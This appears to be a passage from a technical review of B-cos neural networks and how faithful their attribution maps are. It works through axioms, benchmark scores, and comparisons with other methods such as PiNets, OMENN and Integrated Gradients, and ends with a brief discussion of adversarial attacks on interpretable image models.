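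Completeness is one equation in d unknown weights, one for each feature, so it has infinitely many solutions when d is greater than 1. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) treat the equation as a minimum requirement, which they call anchoring, and choose among the solutions by how well they describe other inputs. In one example, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, but many other pairs of numbers also add up to 8. The researchers prefer an explanation if the model gives similar outputs to all the inputs that the explanation scores alike. They prove that finding the best explanation is computationally intractable for neural networks, and they approximate it by testing the linear weights on inputs near the original.

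Ordinary image networks, including those with biases, can also be decomposed exactly. *OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) adds a channel of ones to the image and carries it through the network alongside the activations. Each bias then acts as a weight on this channel, and the method spreads the bias of a convolution evenly over the patch that the filter covers. This gives one number per pixel, and the numbers add up to the logit. But a bias has no location within its patch, so spreading it evenly is a convention, and a different convention would give a different map that is also exact.

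B-cos contributions don't need such a convention, because they use only the factors by which the network multiplied the input. They describe how the network produced this output, but don't necessarily show what it would do with a different input.

### A feature with no contribution can still matter

In the example, the second feature contributes 0, but deleting it raises the output from 1.8 to 3. The feature made the input longer without aligning with the weights, which lowered the cosine. Without it, the input is (3, 0), which points in the same direction as ŵ, so the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1 and the dynamic weights change from (0.6, 0) to (1, 0).

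The gradient includes this indirect effect. For positive x₁, the unit computes f(x) = x₁²/‖x‖, and its slopes at (3, 4) are

∂f/∂x₁ = 2x₁/‖x‖ − x₁³/‖x‖³ = 1.2 − 0.216 = 0.984,

∂f/∂x₂ = −x₁²x₂/‖x‖³ = −0.288.

Multiplying each partial derivative by its input gives contributions of 2.952 and −1.152, which again sum to 1.8. They must sum to the output because the unit's output scales in proportion to its input: f(cx) = c·f(x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x). Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives the same two contributions, since the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

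SHAP gives another exact split if it treats a missing feature as zero. The next table uses each method's contributions to predict the output after deleting one feature.

| Method | Contributions | Predicted output without the second feature | Predicted output without the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weights | 1.8, 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 2.952, −1.152 | 2.952 | −1.152 |
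| SHAP | 2.4, −0.6 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² | 0.648, 1.152 | 0.648 | 1.152 |
| Actual output | | 3 | 0 |

The dynamic weights correctly predict the effect of one deletion, and the gradient comes close for the other. No complete decomposition could predict both, because it would have to assign 1.8 to the first feature and −1.2 to the second, which sum to 0.6 instead of 1.8.

A larger exponent B widens the difference between the two kinds of weights. In this example, the gradient contribution of the second feature is −0.64(B − 1) times the output, which is zero at B = 1, −64% of the output at B = 2 and −128% at B = 3. So although a larger B makes the weights more readable, it also makes them depend more on the rest of the input.

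In dynamic linear networks more generally, a decisive feature can be missing from the explanation. Suppose a lender's network multiplies an applicant's income by 0.5 if the applicant lives in a certain district and by 1 otherwise. The output is exactly a weight times the income, so the contribution map assigns all of it to income and none to the district. An auditor who looked only at the contributions would miss the discrimination. A B-cos unit can't implement an arbitrary rule of this kind by itself, but a transformer's attention weights are also multipliers that depend on the input.

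Wróbel and colleagues present the opposite case, in which input times gradient misses a contribution. The GELU activation function turns an input of −0.75 into about −0.17. The slope is zero at that point, so input times gradient gives a contribution of zero. The dynamic weight is −0.17/−0.75, or about 0.23, and multiplying it by the input gives the full −0.17. Wróbel and colleagues count the zero as an error of the gradient, but the gradient correctly reflects that a tiny change in the input would hardly affect the output, while the dynamic weight accounts for the output's value.

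### Do B-cos explanations satisfy the attribution axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed axioms that a good attribution method should satisfy. Wolf and colleagues, who built the SIC classifier, call an explanation faithful if it meets six of them, and they offer a proof that B-cos explanations do. They explicitly treat W(x) as fixed in the proof, on the grounds that it is constant while one explains a particular input.

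The assumption causes no problem for completeness, because completeness concerns a single input. But most of the other axioms compare several inputs or models, which can have different W(x).

| Axiom | Requirement | Result when W(x) can change |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Contributions add up to the output | Holds |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of two models has the weighted sum of their contributions | Holds if the combined model runs both and adds their outputs |
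| Sensitivity | A feature gets a non-zero contribution if changing it alone changes the output | Fails |
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs on all inputs have identical contributions | Does not follow from the proof |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output contributes zero | Does not follow from the proof |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features get equal contributions | Does not follow from the proof |

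The deletion example is a counterexample to sensitivity. The inputs (3, 4) and (3, 0) differ only in the second feature, and the outputs are 1.8 and 3, yet the second feature contributes 0 in both cases. The error in the proof is the assumption that the other contributions stay the same, when the first feature's contribution rises from 1.8 to 3.

A weaker version of sensitivity does hold. If every feature but one is zero, those features contribute nothing, so by completeness the remaining feature accounts for the whole output.

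The proof of implementation invariance relies on the inference that two networks with the same outputs also have the same W(x). This inference fails because decompositions are not unique. A network that computes x₁x₂ can use x₂ as the weight of x₁ or x₁ as the weight of x₂. For the input (3, 4), the first version attributes the entire output of 12 to x₁, while the second attributes it to x₂. Both versions also violate symmetry, since at (3, 3) one of two interchangeable features receives 9 and the other 0.

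The dummy axiom has a similar problem. If f(x) = x₁, the output at (3, 4) is 3, but the formula f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² attributes 1.92 of it to the irrelevant second feature. The proof uses only the form W(x)x, which both examples share, so it can't establish that B-cos networks satisfy the last three axioms. Neither example is a B-cos network, so B-cos networks might still satisfy these axioms for some other reason.

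### Should the explanation come before the prediction?

Lobet and Chiaromonte object to B-cos explanations on different grounds. They ask that an explanation directly construct the prediction, a property they call explanatory alignment. (This has nothing to do with the cosine similarity between weights and input.) It has three conditions:

- The model itself produces the attributions.
- The attributions yield the prediction through a simple operation, which Lobet and Chiaromonte call immediate precedence.
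- The features that the attributions refer to are fully interpretable.

Their pseudo-linear models meet these conditions by computing

output = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) zᵢ,

where a is a constant, the zᵢ are features chosen by the user and the πᵢ(x) are coefficients from a neural network. For images, the features can be the pixels. In the version that Lobet and Chiaromonte build, called a PiNet, an encoder condenses the image and a decoder expands the result into one coefficient per pixel. The last step multiplies these coefficients by the pixels and adds up the products. Lobet and Chiaromonte call this multiplication the second look, because the model returns to the image after analysing it.

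B-cos networks can be written in the same mathematical form, but Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that they lack immediate precedence. A B-cos network multiplies the pixels by weights in its first layer, then processes the results in many more layers. The pseudo-linear form appears only after someone collapses all the layers into one matrix.

A B-cos network computes W₂(W₁x), while its explanation computes (W₂W₁)x. The two are equal, so the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. But the factors depend on the activations, so the network has to finish its forward pass before anyone can compute the combined matrix W(x).

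A second possible reply is that some explanations cover more of the model than others. The matrix W(x) contains a factor from every layer of a B-cos network, whereas a PiNet's explanation covers only the final multiplication and leaves the encoder and decoder that produce the coefficients a black box. *B-cos GNNs* adds that alignment gives the decomposition "genuine interpretive content beyond formal exactness", because each unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. The formula f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² lacks this connection to learned patterns.

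Lobet and Chiaromonte's experiments confirm that immediate precedence is not enough. They trained PiNets to detect whether a picture of simple shapes contained a triangle. With a crude decoder, the model classified accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles hardly better than chance. With a decoder that preserved the image's spatial layout, the coefficients located them much better. As in SENNs, unconstrained coefficients can produce the right sum without explaining anything.

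With a suitable decoder, the approach can produce useful maps. One PiNet learned to estimate the flooded area in satellite images with only total pixel counts as labels. Its coefficient map overlapped hand-drawn water areas with an intersection over union of 0.256, compared with 0.332 for a similar network trained on the hand-drawn areas.

A PiNet's coefficients also change with the input, so in principle its explanations are no more reliable for predicting the effect of a deletion. To address this, Lobet and Chiaromonte add a training step that multiplies the image by its coefficients, feeds the result back into the model and penalises any change in the coefficients. This made the predictions more stable when the model was given only the highlighted pixels.

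### What the grid pointing game leaves out

If we can't show mathematically that a map is informative, we have to test it experimentally. The main test for B-cos image models is the grid pointing game, which rules out the trivial formula. That formula gives every class the same map up to scale, so with positive logits its average score on a 3 by 3 grid is exactly 1/9, the chance level. The extended B-cos paper reports the following localisation scores for 3 by 3 grids.

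| Network | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, same network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 86.2% | 45.2% | 27.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |

The lead over Integrated Gradients is large even on the same network, so the choice of weights matters as well as the training. The longer training made the ResNet-50 more accurate but lowered its localisation score in this game by 4 points, so the most accurate classifier does not necessarily have the best score.

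The game's scores cover only images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, but explanations are often most needed for uncertain or wrong predictions. In the chest X-ray tests, much less of the positive contribution fell inside the marked area when the network missed the pneumonia.

Smoothing the maps before scoring can also change the result considerably. Suppose a class's own tile has contributions of 12 and −2, and another tile has contributions of 10 and −10. If only positive values count, the class's own tile has 12 of the total 22, a score of 55%. If smoothing first cancels neighbouring values completely, the tiles have totals of 10 and 0, and the score is 100%. The smoothed score measures net evidence, which is reasonable, but it hides the large opposing contributions in the wrong tile.

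The grids are artificial. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch at a time, so most of its inputs look the same as in a normal photograph. Attention connects distant patches, so a grid is much less like a transformer's usual input. Sliding the transformer across the grid only partly solves this, because some windows still contain parts of several photographs.

The game can even penalise a faithful map. If a photograph of a dog contributes weakly to a network's output for "cat", an accurate map shows that contribution and loses points. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the scores improved further when they kept only the roughly 11,300 pixels with the highest contributions, about 2.5% of a 3 by 3 grid. The strongest evidence was therefore consistently in the right tile, and weak contributions elsewhere accounted for some of the lost points.

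A high localisation score also can't show that the network used the object for the right reasons, or that the map would predict the effect of removing part of the object. Deletion tests measure the effect of removal more directly. Wang and colleagues used one kind, word masking, and found mostly better scores for B-cos language models. But as *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out, removing one feature at a time assumes that the model processes each feature independently. That assumption can be false, as it is in the deletion example above.

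### Independent evaluations

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, ran the most detailed outside test of B-cos explanations. None of them is a B-cos researcher, although they thank Böhle and Schiele for feedback. They generated images of 50 artificial bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. This let them remove a beak cleanly instead of blacking out pixels. They also removed parts from many of the training images, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

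They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods on three main measures:

- Completeness, in this benchmark's sense, measures whether the explanation identifies the parts that the decision depends on, without highlighting irrelevant ones.
- Correctness compares the ranking of the parts by contribution with their ranking by how far the logit falls when each part is removed. The score is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relationship.
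- Contrastivity tests whether explanations for two different classes highlight the parts belonging to each.

| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, GradCAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16, GradCAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
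| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that the B-cos network outperforms competing methods on the same architecture. But its lead over Integrated Gradients is only 0.01, and two training runs of the same ordinary ResNet-50 differed by up to 0.008. Integrated Gradients also distinguished the classes better. Yet in the grid pointing game it was more than 60 points behind on an ordinary ResNet-50, so finding the right photograph in a grid is evidently a different task from telling apart the parts of one bird.

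A correctness of 0.69 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.38, so B-cos contributions give some indication of which part matters most to the logit, but not a reliable one. One would expect this if removing a part also changes the weights of the others. The same explanation fits BagNet's higher scores, because BagNet scores patches separately and removing one leaves the contributions of distant patches unchanged. Hesse and colleagues likewise suggest that BagNet does well because it processes pixels more independently. They found that every method they examined was weak on correctness, and they suggest that a map of separate contributions may be too simple a description of these models.

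The B-cos network also relied on the background more than the other networks in the table. Removing a background object left its logit nearly unchanged in 87% of cases, compared with 99% to 100% for the ordinary ResNet-50, VGG-16 and BagNet. This reliance is a shortcoming of the trained network, not of its explanations, and a faithful map should show it.

When both methods use a ResNet-50, B-cos scores higher than OMENN on the same benchmark, 0.82 to 0.74. *OMENN* concludes that its method surpasses B-cos, but it compares a mean of 0.87 from a vision transformer with B-cos figures that match those Hesse and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-50. Wróbel and colleagues also discard negative contributions, remove outliers and smooth the map, so the displayed map no longer adds up to the logit.

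Two further outside studies support particular design choices. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* found that removing biases and batch normalisation made attributions more accurate in ResNets and VGG networks, while greater depth made them less accurate. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for vision transformers, uses the built-in B-cos maps as a baseline. On two localisation measures, these maps scored higher for B-cos transformers with a convolutional stem (87.66 and 75.61) than for those without one (79.67 and 69.41). Böhle and colleagues had found a similar advantage on 2 by 2 grids, where a stem raised the Base model's score from 74.6% to 86.5%.

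### Attacks on the explanations

No published attack appears to target B-cos explanations specifically. The closest evidence comes from other networks that are supposed to be interpretable by design. Small changes to an image could alter a SENN's concepts without altering its prediction. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked networks that classify images by their similarity to learned prototypes. They manipulated the prototypes and also planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. They warn that such models can create a false sense of security, because people tend to accept a picture that confirms what they expected to see.

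Completeness does not prevent this kind of manipulation. If an attacker shifts contributions from one part of an image to another, their sum can stay the same, and the map is still exact for the altered image. Alignment pressure might make the shift harder, since the weights have to resemble a pattern in the input, but this is untested. The networks that used image edges to raise the scores of all classes show that training alone can produce exact maps that obscure the evidence for a class. A direct test would search for the smallest change to an image that alters the contribution map but keeps the logits fixed, much as Zheng and colleagues did with the concepts of a SENN.
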